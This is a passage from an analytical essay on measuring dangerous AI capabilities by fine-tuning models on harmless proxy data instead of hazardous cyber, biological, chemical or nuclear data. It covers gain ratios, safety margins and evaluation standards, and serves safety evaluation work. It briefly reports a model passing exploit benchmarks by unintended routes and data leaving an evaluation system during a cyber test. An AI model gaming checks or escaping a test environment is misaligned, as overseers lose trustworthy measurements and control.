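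Critics worry that access controls could slow ordinary science. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that the scheme might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. That would have helped once officials recognised the pandemic, but perhaps not in the first weeks, when researchers would have had to wait for a decision.

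### Legal limits and voluntary caution

Evaluators avoid much of the data that the law would let them use. The documents that OpenAI filtered out of gpt-oss's pretraining data presumably came mostly from public sources, so export law probably did not stop the company from training a test copy on them. O'Brien's, Wei's and Black's teams did train on threat-related material that was already public. Some evaluators also choose to withhold results. The Law Reform Institute, for example, did not name the categories of equipment it had tested, to avoid helping anyone evade the controls.

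This caution is often sensible, but a developer that says it "could not" test with target data may mean that the law forbids it, that somebody else owns the data, or that the company decided against it. A licence or a change in the law would help in the first case. In the second, the evaluator needs the owner's cooperation, for example when a state holds a private collection of software vulnerabilities. In the third, the company could run the test in a more secure environment. Safety reports would be easier to judge if developers said which reason applied to each kind of missing data.

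### Who could run a target-data test

For nuclear weapons, only a government with its own weapons data could run the full comparison. In the United States, that means the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, with cleared staff and computers approved for classified work. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that the laboratories' supercomputers can simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects, and that the results can be used to train models. A developer could give a laboratory a copy of its model and the version it had trained on proxy data. The laboratory would train another copy on classified data and score all three on the same classified test. It would then have to keep or destroy the copy trained on classified data.

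Officials would decide what the developer could publish. The classifier project suggests they may clear summary figures, since Anthropic published the classifier's detection rates but not what the NNSA had learned about Claude. A gain ratio contains no weapon design, but it reveals how much secret data would add to a public model, and officials might consider that too useful to an adversary. They could still tell the developer privately whether its proxy test had come close to the result with the secret data.

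In biology and chemistry, more organisations could fine-tune on hazardous data. Any university or company may train on published material, subject to laws like Britain's on collecting information. An American company could add proprietary data if it restricted the controlled parts to American staff and foreign staff for whom it had or did not need a licence. It could also bring in a foreign government institute, because the EAR have an exception for agencies that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation. Sharing military biological data with any foreign participant would need State Department approval, and the government holds most of that data.

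These evaluators could publish the scores, the gain ratio and a general description of both datasets. They should withhold the hazardous data, the retrained weights and the model's answers, even where the law would allow publication. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment without these, so a second approved team would have to check it. How far harmless data falls short would still have to be measured separately for each field, but a few checked ratios would give evaluators who have only harmless data something to compare their results with.

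## How close proxy data can come in cyber, biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons

Until someone measures gain ratios with real hazardous data, evaluators have to judge from the nature of each field how far harmless data is likely to fall short. It helps to ask whether the real material is public, whether harmless work uses the same skills, whether the evaluator can check success safely, and whether anyone can tell how far the proxy data is from the target. The answers differ greatly between cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons.

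### Known software flaws are close to the real thing

Of the four fields, cybersecurity allows the closest proxies. Much of the most widely used software is open source, and public records describe the flaws that its makers have fixed. An evaluator can restore an old version of a program that still has a flaw and ask a model to break into it. This takes much the same skill as a real attack, and an automated test can check whether the model succeeded.

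*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks of this kind. An exploit is a working attack on a flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and automatically checks how much control the model gains. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. One other model did so in two, and only with special tools. ExploitGym uses 898 patched flaws from a wider range of software. The model has to break in and retrieve a hidden string, as in a CTF challenge.

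A model can break in and pass an automatic check without using the skill under test. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved 226 strings but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. The older Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved 36 and used the intended flaw for 15. ExploitGym counts only successes that use the intended flaw, which makes sense for studying a particular skill. Someone estimating danger should probably count every success, since an attacker can use any way in.

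Another weakness of old flaws as test material is that the model may have read about them in training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic turned to unknown flaws partly for this reason, since a model cannot remember a flaw that nobody had reported. The team concentrated on a type of error that existing tools can confirm reliably. It sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

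A strong model can now build a private collection of vulnerabilities from open-source software, which seemed out of an evaluator's reach when Goemans and colleagues raised the problem of such collections in 2024. Training on the collection would supply the target-trained score that OpenAI's study of gpt-oss lacked. The evaluator would then have to guard the collection as well as the model, because more than 99% of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues found were still unpatched when they wrote.

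### Puzzles and live networks

A test built on a puzzle or a single flaw covers one skill at a time, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across several machines. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts.

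A simple calculation shows how little a puzzle score says about a long attack. Suppose that an attack has $n$ steps and that the model completes each one with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before. It then finishes the attack with probability

$$p^n$$

At 73% per step, a 32-step attack would succeed about once in 24,000 attempts. To succeed in three attempts out of ten, the model needs about 96% per step. (Real steps vary in difficulty, and most are presumably easier than an expert puzzle.)

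AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. On the same assumptions, that requires a success rate of about 98.4% per step, only two percentage points higher than before. A test made of separate puzzles could easily miss a gain that small, so training data that seemed to add nothing on puzzles might still double a model's success on networks. With ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between the two versions, but the newer one also finished a second network that the earlier one could not.

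These networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones because they have no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it is developing ranges with monitoring and live responses. Training on proxy data from puzzles or undefended networks leaves the same gap, because it does not teach a model to stay hidden, which a real attacker may need to do.

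Puzzles also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest puzzles, which take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks but limits each puzzle attempt to 2.5 million, because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate how long a task the newest models can handle. The limit is sensible for comparing models over time, but it lowers their scores, and a worst-case estimate should not understate what a model can do.

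More realistic tests carry their own risks. In July 2026, AISI detected data leaving one of its testing systems during a cyber evaluation with open internet access.

### General coding as proxy data for hacking

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that ordinary programming may be better proxy data for hacking than OpenAI's few hundred puzzles were for gpt-oss. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train the model's cyber abilities, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to let selected organisations use the model for defence, gives the same explanation. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Carlini's team repeated the experiment.

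Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. Earlier models were also already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

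Epoch AI therefore supports Anthropic on how much the model's exploit skill improved, but did not test where the skill came from. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and "did not explicitly train" could still be true if that data included a good deal of security material. Public code contains many fixes for security flaws, often with notes on what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the same improvements help the model both patch flaws and exploit them. General coding data may work well as a proxy partly because some of it is already close to target data.

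Similar growth rates in cyber and software tasks are consistent with Anthropic's explanation but don't prove it. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. A shared skill would produce similar rates, but so would training models on both kinds of task.

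*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) argues the opposite, that traditional training on code does not transfer effectively to security. Its claim refers to earlier work on software engineering, much of it with open models far weaker than Mythos Preview. Both views could be right. A modest amount of coding practice might not fix general weaknesses like those that limited gpt-oss at hacking, but the far larger improvements behind Mythos Preview apparently did.

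### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, offers a rough check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the model had no specific training on cyber tasks and that its skill in them probably reflects general gains. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports leading results on tests of coding and knowledge work, but places the model behind Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on cybersecurity. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic says that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remains substantially behind at exploiting them.

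A blog post by onyxdigital, *It was in the system card*, gives the figures for one test of exploitation, in which each model had 250 attempts to turn crashes in Firefox into working exploits:

| Model | Working exploits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% |

Take Opus 4.8 as the starting point, Opus 5 as the model trained on proxy data and Mythos 5 as the one trained on target data. The gain ratio is then

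$$G = \frac{131 - 22}{221 - 22} = \frac{109}{199} \approx 0.55$$

The models would have to differ only in their cyber training for this calculation to show that general training gives about half the benefit of cyber training. But Mythos 5 may be the stronger model overall. It may also have had no special cyber training, if Anthropic built it the way it says it built Mythos Preview. In that case, the calculation would compare two levels of general ability and would not measure the effect of proxy data.

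The comparison is more useful as a warning about testing only whether a model can find flaws. An evaluator who did that would have rated Opus 5 nearly level with Mythos 5 and missed the large difference in how well they could exploit those flaws. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests.

Anthropic also seems to think that cyber skill is at least partly separable from general skill. ITPro reported that the company tried to reduce cyber abilities in particular while training Opus 4.7. If that can work, two models with the same coding ability could differ in hacking ability, so general coding is an imperfect proxy for hacking.

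If general training does produce hacking ability, open-weight models will gain it without their developers using any hazardous data. AISI found that open models trailed the best closed models on cyber tests by less than they did in 2025, when the lag was 6 to 10 months. It cautions that this finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview.

### Biology shares its techniques, but text tests miss hands-on skill

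In biology, much of the literature is open, and harmless research uses many of the same techniques as hazardous research. Someone who grows ordinary cells uses similar equipment and makes similar mistakes to someone doing hazardous work. Ordinary laboratory data should therefore be good proxy data for general technique. Testing what a model has learned from this data is harder, because a language model cannot do the laboratory work itself, so evaluators mostly ask it to write or correct instructions.

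Even in written tests, practical and factual questions can give different results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested recent models on correcting laboratory protocols and on hazardous biological knowledge, and rated the risk lower on the protocols. Training on papers could widen this difference by teaching facts faster than practical judgment. The small gain on laboratory protocols in the BioAlchemy results is consistent with this.

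Automated tests may also fail to separate models that differ in ability. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology and chemistry tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field. The automated tests include harmless stand-ins with definite answers, such as predicting how well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will package genetic material. If such tasks cannot distinguish Opus 5 from Mythos 5, they might not distinguish a proxy-trained model from a target-trained one either, and the gain ratio would be near 1 even if the two models differed in ability.

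A more direct test has people do harmless laboratory work with a model's help. The trial with 153 participants did this and found no significant effect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, say that many such studies have too few participants or lack a control group. They recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, and giving the people without AI their usual tools, such as web search.

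Small trials can miss large effects when few people succeed. Suppose that one novice in twenty can complete a task unaided, or about four people in a group of 76. If eight succeed in a second group of 76 with AI, the success rate has doubled, but chance could easily explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

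A gain ratio for hands-on work would need far more people. The evaluator would have to run three groups, helped by the original model, the proxy-trained model and the target-trained model. Suppose that 5%, 10% and 15% of them completed the task, which would give a gain ratio of 0.5. The number of people $n$ needed in each group to tell the last two rates apart, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, is roughly

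$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \left(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85\right)}{(0.15 - 0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

That is more than 2,000 people in all, and one group would use a model deliberately trained on hazardous data. No laboratory is likely to run such a trial. For practical skill in biology, evaluators will probably have to rely on written tests and a few small trials, neither of which can measure the ratio well.

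The distance between proxy and hazardous data is also hard to judge. Viral genomes have a family tree, which the Evo 2 experiments used to show how quickly transfer falls off with distance. Laboratory techniques have no such tree, and two procedures that look almost identical on paper may differ in a step that takes months of practice.

### Chemistry is easier to check, but few tests take advantage of it

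Ordinary chemistry also has a vast open literature, and its basic operations are common to harmless and hazardous work. Success is somewhat easier to check than in biology, because standard instruments can measure how much of the expected product a harmless reaction gives and how pure it is. An evaluator could therefore test whether a model's advice works in practice without making anything dangerous.

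Evaluators often rely on questions instead. Shanghai AI Lab tested chemistry only through hazardous knowledge and reasoning, and had no equivalent of its biology protocol test. It could not rule out that most models had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks, and said that stronger claims would need more detailed study. A model can score well on such questions without being able to guide someone through a practical problem, and training on textbooks could raise its score without giving it that ability.

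Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training on harmless data from a neighbouring subfield closed about 40% of the gap to a stronger model. Training on harmful data closed more of the gap, and training on data from distant fields closed much less.

Closeness of subject therefore seems to matter in chemistry, as relatedness did among viruses. An evaluator who uses general science as proxy data is likely to underestimate what an attacker could achieve. Chemists can calculate how similar two molecules are, which gives outsiders a rough measure of how close proxy data is to hazardous data. But this measure covers only structure. Similar molecules can present very different practical problems, and the measure leaves out unpublished experience of production and handling.

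### Nuclear weapons and the unknown distance

Outsiders have the least data to work with in nuclear weapons research. Textbooks cover the physics of fission, but weapon-design data is secret by law. Open physics data can teach a model the general principles, but it lacks the measurements and tested choices that weapons designers rely on.

An evaluator could still fine-tune a model on open physics and see its scores on reactor problems improve, but would find it very hard to tell what the improvement meant for weapons. Suppose a weapon design needs 100 pieces of knowledge and, as in the toy model from Donoway and colleagues, none can be missing. A model with 50 pieces and a model with 95 would both fail, but the second would be much more dangerous if its user had the other five. Outsiders do not know how many pieces a real design needs or how many are already public.

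They also cannot grade the answers. An outside physicist could find errors in the unclassified physics but could not confirm that an answer without them would work. Secrecy rules bind the experts who could confirm that.

A group with a sound nuclear weapon design would still need fissile material, which is very hard to obtain. This difficulty lowers the risk from a model that can provide hazardous weapons information, but it does not help an evaluator find out how much of that information the model can provide.

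### Putting tasks on a common scale

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how close proxy tasks are to dangerous ones by describing tasks along several dimensions and calculating their similarity. Before relying on a harmless test to predict a dangerous ability, researchers would check that it predicts performance on other harmless tasks within a chosen range of similarity. The proposal's example of strong prediction is an $R^2$ above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the prediction, meaning that the prediction explains more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

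That is a low bar for a safety decision. With an $R^2$ of 0.25, the typical error is still

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.87$$

of what it would be if the evaluator ignored the proxy test and always guessed the average. If scores on the target tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the proxy test reduces the typical error only to about 17. An evaluator whose model scored ten points below a danger threshold could draw little comfort from it.

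Researchers could apply the same idea to proxy data by measuring gain ratios for many pairs of harmless tasks at known distances, fitting a curve, and using it to estimate the ratio for a hazardous task from its place on the scale. The curve would be least reliable where harmful work has no harmless counterpart, such as staying hidden on a defended network. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that findings from harmless tasks do not carry over easily to harmful ones, because harmful tasks involve concealed methods and the evaluator has to consider a determined attacker instead of an average user.

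The hazardous task can be placed on the scale only if someone can describe it. Cyber evaluators can do this in detail, and biologists and chemists can do it in part. Only a cleared laboratory could do it for nuclear weapons.

The table compares the four fields from the point of view of an evaluator outside government:

| Question | Cyber | Biology | Chemistry | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
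| Is the real material public? | Known flaws are, but private collections are not | Much of the literature is, but some data and practical knowledge are not | Much of the literature is, but some production knowledge is not | General physics is, but weapon-design data is secret |
| Does harmless work use the same skills? | Yes, except for evading defenders | Yes for many techniques | Yes for basic operations | Only for general physics and engineering |
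| Can the evaluator check success safely? | Yes, automatically, if the test system stays isolated | In text, or in slow and costly trials of harmless work | In text, or by running harmless reactions | Only on open physics problems |
| Can the evaluator judge the distance to the target? | Fairly well for known flaws, poorly for defended networks | Roughly for viral genomes, poorly for laboratory skill | Roughly for molecular structure, poorly for practical work | No |
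| What is proxy data most likely to miss? | Stealth and private knowledge of flaws | Hands-on skill and unpublished results | Experience of production and handling | Classified measurements and design choices |

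## What a proxy-trained score can support in a safety argument

If training on proxy data alone raises a model's score above a danger threshold, the evaluator does not need to know the gain ratio, because an attacker could use the same data. The ratio matters when the score stays below the threshold and the developer wants to claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

### The argument and its break-even ratio

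Take a model that scores 30 on a test in a hazardous field once its refusals are gone, and 42 after training on proxy data. Experts have put the danger threshold at 60. (All these figures are invented.) The inability claim then needs four premises:

- A model that scores below 60 cannot give dangerous help.
- The model scores 30 before proxy training and 42 after it.
- Training on target data would not raise the score to 60.
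- An attacker could not make up the remaining distance in another way, such as better tools, more attempts or a later training method.

Of these, the evaluator has measured only the two scores. The gain ratio enters with the claim about target data. Rearranging its definition gives a predicted score:

$$S_{\text{target}} = S_0 + \frac{S_{\text{proxy}} - S_0}{G}$$

With a gain ratio of 2/3, the 12 points from proxy data correspond to 18 from target data, and the predicted score is 48. With a ratio of 0.3 they correspond to 40, and the prediction is 70. The argument breaks even where the prediction equals the threshold:

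$$G_{\text{min}} = \frac{S_{\text{proxy}} - S_0}{S_{\text{danger}} - S_0} = \frac{42 - 30}{60 - 30} = 0.4$$

The argument fails if the ratio is below 0.4. A developer can calculate this minimum without using any hazardous data and could print it in every safety report, so that readers can judge whether a ratio that high is plausible. A developer who argues only that 42 is well below 60 tacitly assumes that the ratio is above 0.4.

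A low break-even ratio is not reassuring in itself, because worse proxy data lowers the true ratio too. Had the proxy data been worse and raised the score only to 33, the break-even ratio would drop to 0.1. If target data would add 30 points, the true ratio would also drop, from 0.4 to 0.1, and would equal the break-even ratio in both cases. When proxy training adds nothing, the formula predicts that target data would add nothing either, whatever positive ratio one uses. OpenAI's cyber training of gpt-oss came close to this case, with a small gain that was within the margin of error.

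### Errors in the scores and the ratio

Dividing by the ratio magnifies any error in the scores. With a ratio of 0.5, the predicted score is 54, which looks safe. But if each measured score has a standard error of two points, about what a test of 500 questions would give, the 95% interval for the prediction runs from roughly 45 to 63. That interval leaves out error in the ratio, which is never exact. An error of 0.2 in the ratio also matters more when it raises the prediction, which is the dangerous direction. Lowering the ratio from 2/3 to 0.47 raises the prediction by nearly 8 points, while raising it to 0.87 lowers the prediction by only about 4.

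A threshold based on human performance is itself uncertain. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts average 62% on a test, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If the true danger threshold could lie anywhere between 50% and 70%, the break-even ratio could range from 0.6 down to 0.3.

Score ceilings make proxy data look better than it is. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models level off well below 100% on several biology benchmarks, including the biology part of WMDP, probably in part because the answer keys contain mistakes. For example, on a test where no model can score above 80, proxy data might raise a model's score from 50 to 65, while target data raises it to 80 instead of the 95 it would have reached without the ceiling. The measured ratio of the two gains is then 0.5 instead of 0.33. For the model that went from 30 to 42, this lowers the predicted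 score from 66 to 54, so the flaw in the test makes a safety argument succeed when it should have failed.

A ratio taken from another field is even less reliable. Training the genome model on bacteriophages gave about 0.36 of the gain from training it on human viruses, which would put the predicted score at 63. Reinforcement learning on a different mix of biology questions gave a ratio of 0.82, which would put the score at 45. A developer who could choose either ratio could reach either conclusion. Neither experiment used the model under test, and a model whose developer filtered out the hazardous documents may have a far lower ratio than either.

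### What standards and frameworks ask about the data

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the Code must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and it lists fine-tuning as one way to do so. If the relevant attacker is a state with a private collection of software flaws, the company arguably has to train on a comparable collection. But the requirement does not mention training data, and a company could just as easily read it as requiring equal skill and computing power.

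The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities and for later improvements in the model. The company must explain this margin to the EU's AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for release would no longer hold. A break-even ratio belongs in that description. In the example, the developer would write that its case fails if target data adds more than two and a half times as much as proxy data did. The rules on margins do not require such a ratio, and the only stand-ins the Code lists among its evaluation methods are "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which replace the test rather than the training data.

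NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US national standards agency, advises evaluators to raise scores as far as they can, including by fine-tuning. It says that evaluators with fewer resources than an attacker would have should allow for that gap when they interpret the results. Its appendix on chemical and biological risk lists "fine-tuning on private datasets" among the things an attacker might do, but the draft's advice on measurement includes no way to estimate the size of the gap.

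NIST gives much fuller advice on proxy tests. It ranks them by how close they are to the dangerous task, from a version with only the danger removed to a task that uses similar skills, and warns that distantly related tasks are useful only where a large error is acceptable. It recommends that scientists and security experts check the link between the proxy and the dangerous task, and that evaluators use several tasks. When a red team attacks a model's safeguards, its substitute goal should be at least as easy as the real one, so that failing at the substitute is evidence that the team would also fail at the real goal. This rule is hard to apply to training data. People can often tell which of two tasks is easier, but here the evaluator would need proxy data at least as useful to the model as the attacker's data, which the evaluator has never seen.

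STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, requires a report that mentions fine-tuning to describe the dataset for full credit, because readers learn very little from the words "custom fine-tuning" alone. The report does not have to say how close the dataset is to hazardous material. STREAM grades the reporting rather than the test, so a company could earn full credit by accurately describing very poor proxy data. If the details are sensitive, the company can show them to an outside body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for the work. A body that knows the hazardous field could also judge how far the proxy data falls short of hazardous material.

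Developers' published reports contained far less than this in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' disclosures about their models against the EU Code's requirement. Anthropic reported testing weapons-related risks with versions of Claude that do not refuse requests. OpenAI also reported using such versions of its models but did not specify for which tests. Google DeepMind listed tools, repeated attempts and careful prompting, but no fine-tuning. The comparison lists nothing for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, although Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6 were open-weight models. No entry describes training on a hazardous subject or on a substitute for one.

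As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. They add that the field has no standard procedure for such tests, even though many studies have found that the dataset's contents strongly affect the result.

In a framework that Z.AI co-wrote, Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before open-weight release. They judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and they count proprietary data among that actor's resources, but they do not say what testers should train on in its place. They also write that ordinary tests give only a lower limit on worst-case behaviour, while tests that modify the model give "tighter upper bounds". This overstates what a test with proxy data can show, because such a test raises the lower limit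 but sets no upper one. Their call for lower danger thresholds for open models would offset some of the error, but they give no figure.

### Measuring the ratio in harmless fields

A developer could remove one source of error by using its own model for two-arm tests between harmless fields, with one copy trained on each field. The main objection is that the hazardous field may be unlike any harmless one, especially in how much of it the pretraining data contained.

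The best reply is to test many pairs of fields, including some that are new to the model, and to rely on the lowest ratio instead of the average. If the hazardous pair were a random draw from the same population as $n$ harmless pairs, the chance that its ratio would be lower than all of theirs is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Nineteen pairs would bring this down to 5%, but the true chance may be higher because nobody can show that weapons research is a random draw from a population of harmless subjects. The lowest of the 19 ratios might be close to zero, and then hardly any model would pass. That strictness would be justified, because such a low ratio would mean that proxy data sometimes fails almost completely for this model, and nobody has shown why the hazardous field should be different.

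An evaluator who is allowed to hold some material from the hazardous field can bring the experiment closer to the danger by training on most of the field's milder branches and testing on one held out, as the Evo 2 researchers did with groups of viruses. Repeating this with nearer and more distant branches gives an idea of how quickly the benefit of training falls with distance, without training on the most dangerous branch. Critics can object that this branch lies outside the measured range, where the benefit may drop suddenly, as it did between species and genus in one of the virus families.

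This objection counts more against a favourable result than an unfavourable one. A gain that holds across the mild branches might still collapse at the dangerous one, but if it collapses between two mild branches, the evaluator has good reason to stop relying on proxy data for that field.

### Training on the real material under guard

The most direct way to measure a dangerous capability is to have a secure government facility train a copy of the model on target data and release only the scores. NIST sees a role for government agencies in studying sensitive misuse risks in classified settings. It notes that agencies know about threats and past incidents, and that companies know their own models.

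However, the facility would be building the kind of model that people fear. Someone could steal it, or the government could decide to keep it for its own use. NIST warns that imitating an attacker realistically can be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical". Supporters of such tests can answer that an open-weight release lets anyone with the data try to build the same model, while a laboratory can work on isolated computers and delete its copy afterwards.

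That answer is persuasive for a model that the developer would release anyway. It is less persuasive for a model that fails the test and stays private, since the test would be the only reason the dangerous copy exists. A stopping rule would reduce this risk. In the example, the laboratory could end training as soon as the score reached 60. By then it would know that the safety argument fails and that the gain ratio is at most 0.4, and it would not need to measure how much more dangerous the model could become. A copy that has just reached the threshold still needs guarding, so these runs should probably be rare. Even a few would let evaluators check whether ratios from harmless fields had predicted the results.

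### Setting a safety margin

When nobody can measure the ratio, a developer can leave a margin, for instance by treating 50 as the limit when danger starts at 60. A fixed margin is easy to explain, but it assumes a different gain ratio for each model:

| Score before training | Gain ratio needed for a proxy-trained score of 50 to be safe |
|---|---|
| 45 | Above 0.33 |
| 30 | Above 0.67 |
| 10 | Above 0.80 |

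The ten-point margin is therefore least cautious about the models that start lowest. These are likely to include models with filtered training data, whose true ratios are probably the lowest of all. It would be better to choose a cautious ratio first and calculate the limit from it:

$$S_{\text{limit}} = S_0 + G \, (S_{\text{danger}} - S_0)$$

With a ratio of 0.3, the limit is 39 for the model that starts at 30, so its score of 42 would fail. For a model that starts at 10, the limit is 25.

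If a developer fixes the ratio before the training run and publishes it with the result, it can answer the complaint that it picked a margin to let its model pass. STREAM already asks companies to state what findings would overturn their conclusions and whether they registered these in advance. The choice of ratio is still a judgment that some will call arbitrary, but readers who think it too high can substitute their own and check whether the model still passes.

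### Comparison with models already available

Many people in the field think a safety argument should look at marginal risk rather than an absolute ceiling. Marginal risk is how far a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way. NIST's draft covers only marginal risk. The EU Code lets a company skip outside evaluation of a model that is no more capable than an accepted reference model, provided the company foresees no materially different danger.

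As with gpt-oss and its rivals, the missing target data lowers both models' scores, so a proxy test is better suited to this kind of comparison than to finding a ceiling. But the errors cancel only if the two models have similar gain ratios. For example, if the new model goes from 30 to 42 with proxy data and an available model goes from 30 to 44, the new model looks slightly safer. But if their gain ratios are 0.4 and 0.7, target data would raise the new model to 60 and the available model only to 50. This could happen if the new model learns faster but its developer filtered out the hazardous documents, so that it has little hazardous knowledge for proxy data to bring out. Running the same two-arm tests on both models would give some warning of this. Comparing an open model with a closed one has a further problem, because the closed model's developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

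Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases add up, which is the usual objection to the marginal view. If the best open model would score 45 after training on target data and every new release adds three points, each developer can truthfully say that its model is barely more capable than what people can already download, even though the fifth release scores 60. For this reason, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend. Comparing every release with one fixed model, instead of with the latest, would reveal the cumulative increase. The EU Code partly addresses the problem because it requires a reference model to either predate the Code or have passed a full risk assessment, but it allows companies to disregard minor increases that they consider immaterial.

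Until a freely available model has crossed the absolute ceiling, a developer needs an absolute estimate to know whether its own release would be the first to cross it, and that estimate depends on the gain ratio. After that, defenders of the marginal view can fairly argue that the ceiling is of little use. If people can already download a model that would score 62 after fine-tuning on target data, holding back another that would score 61 prevents very little harm.
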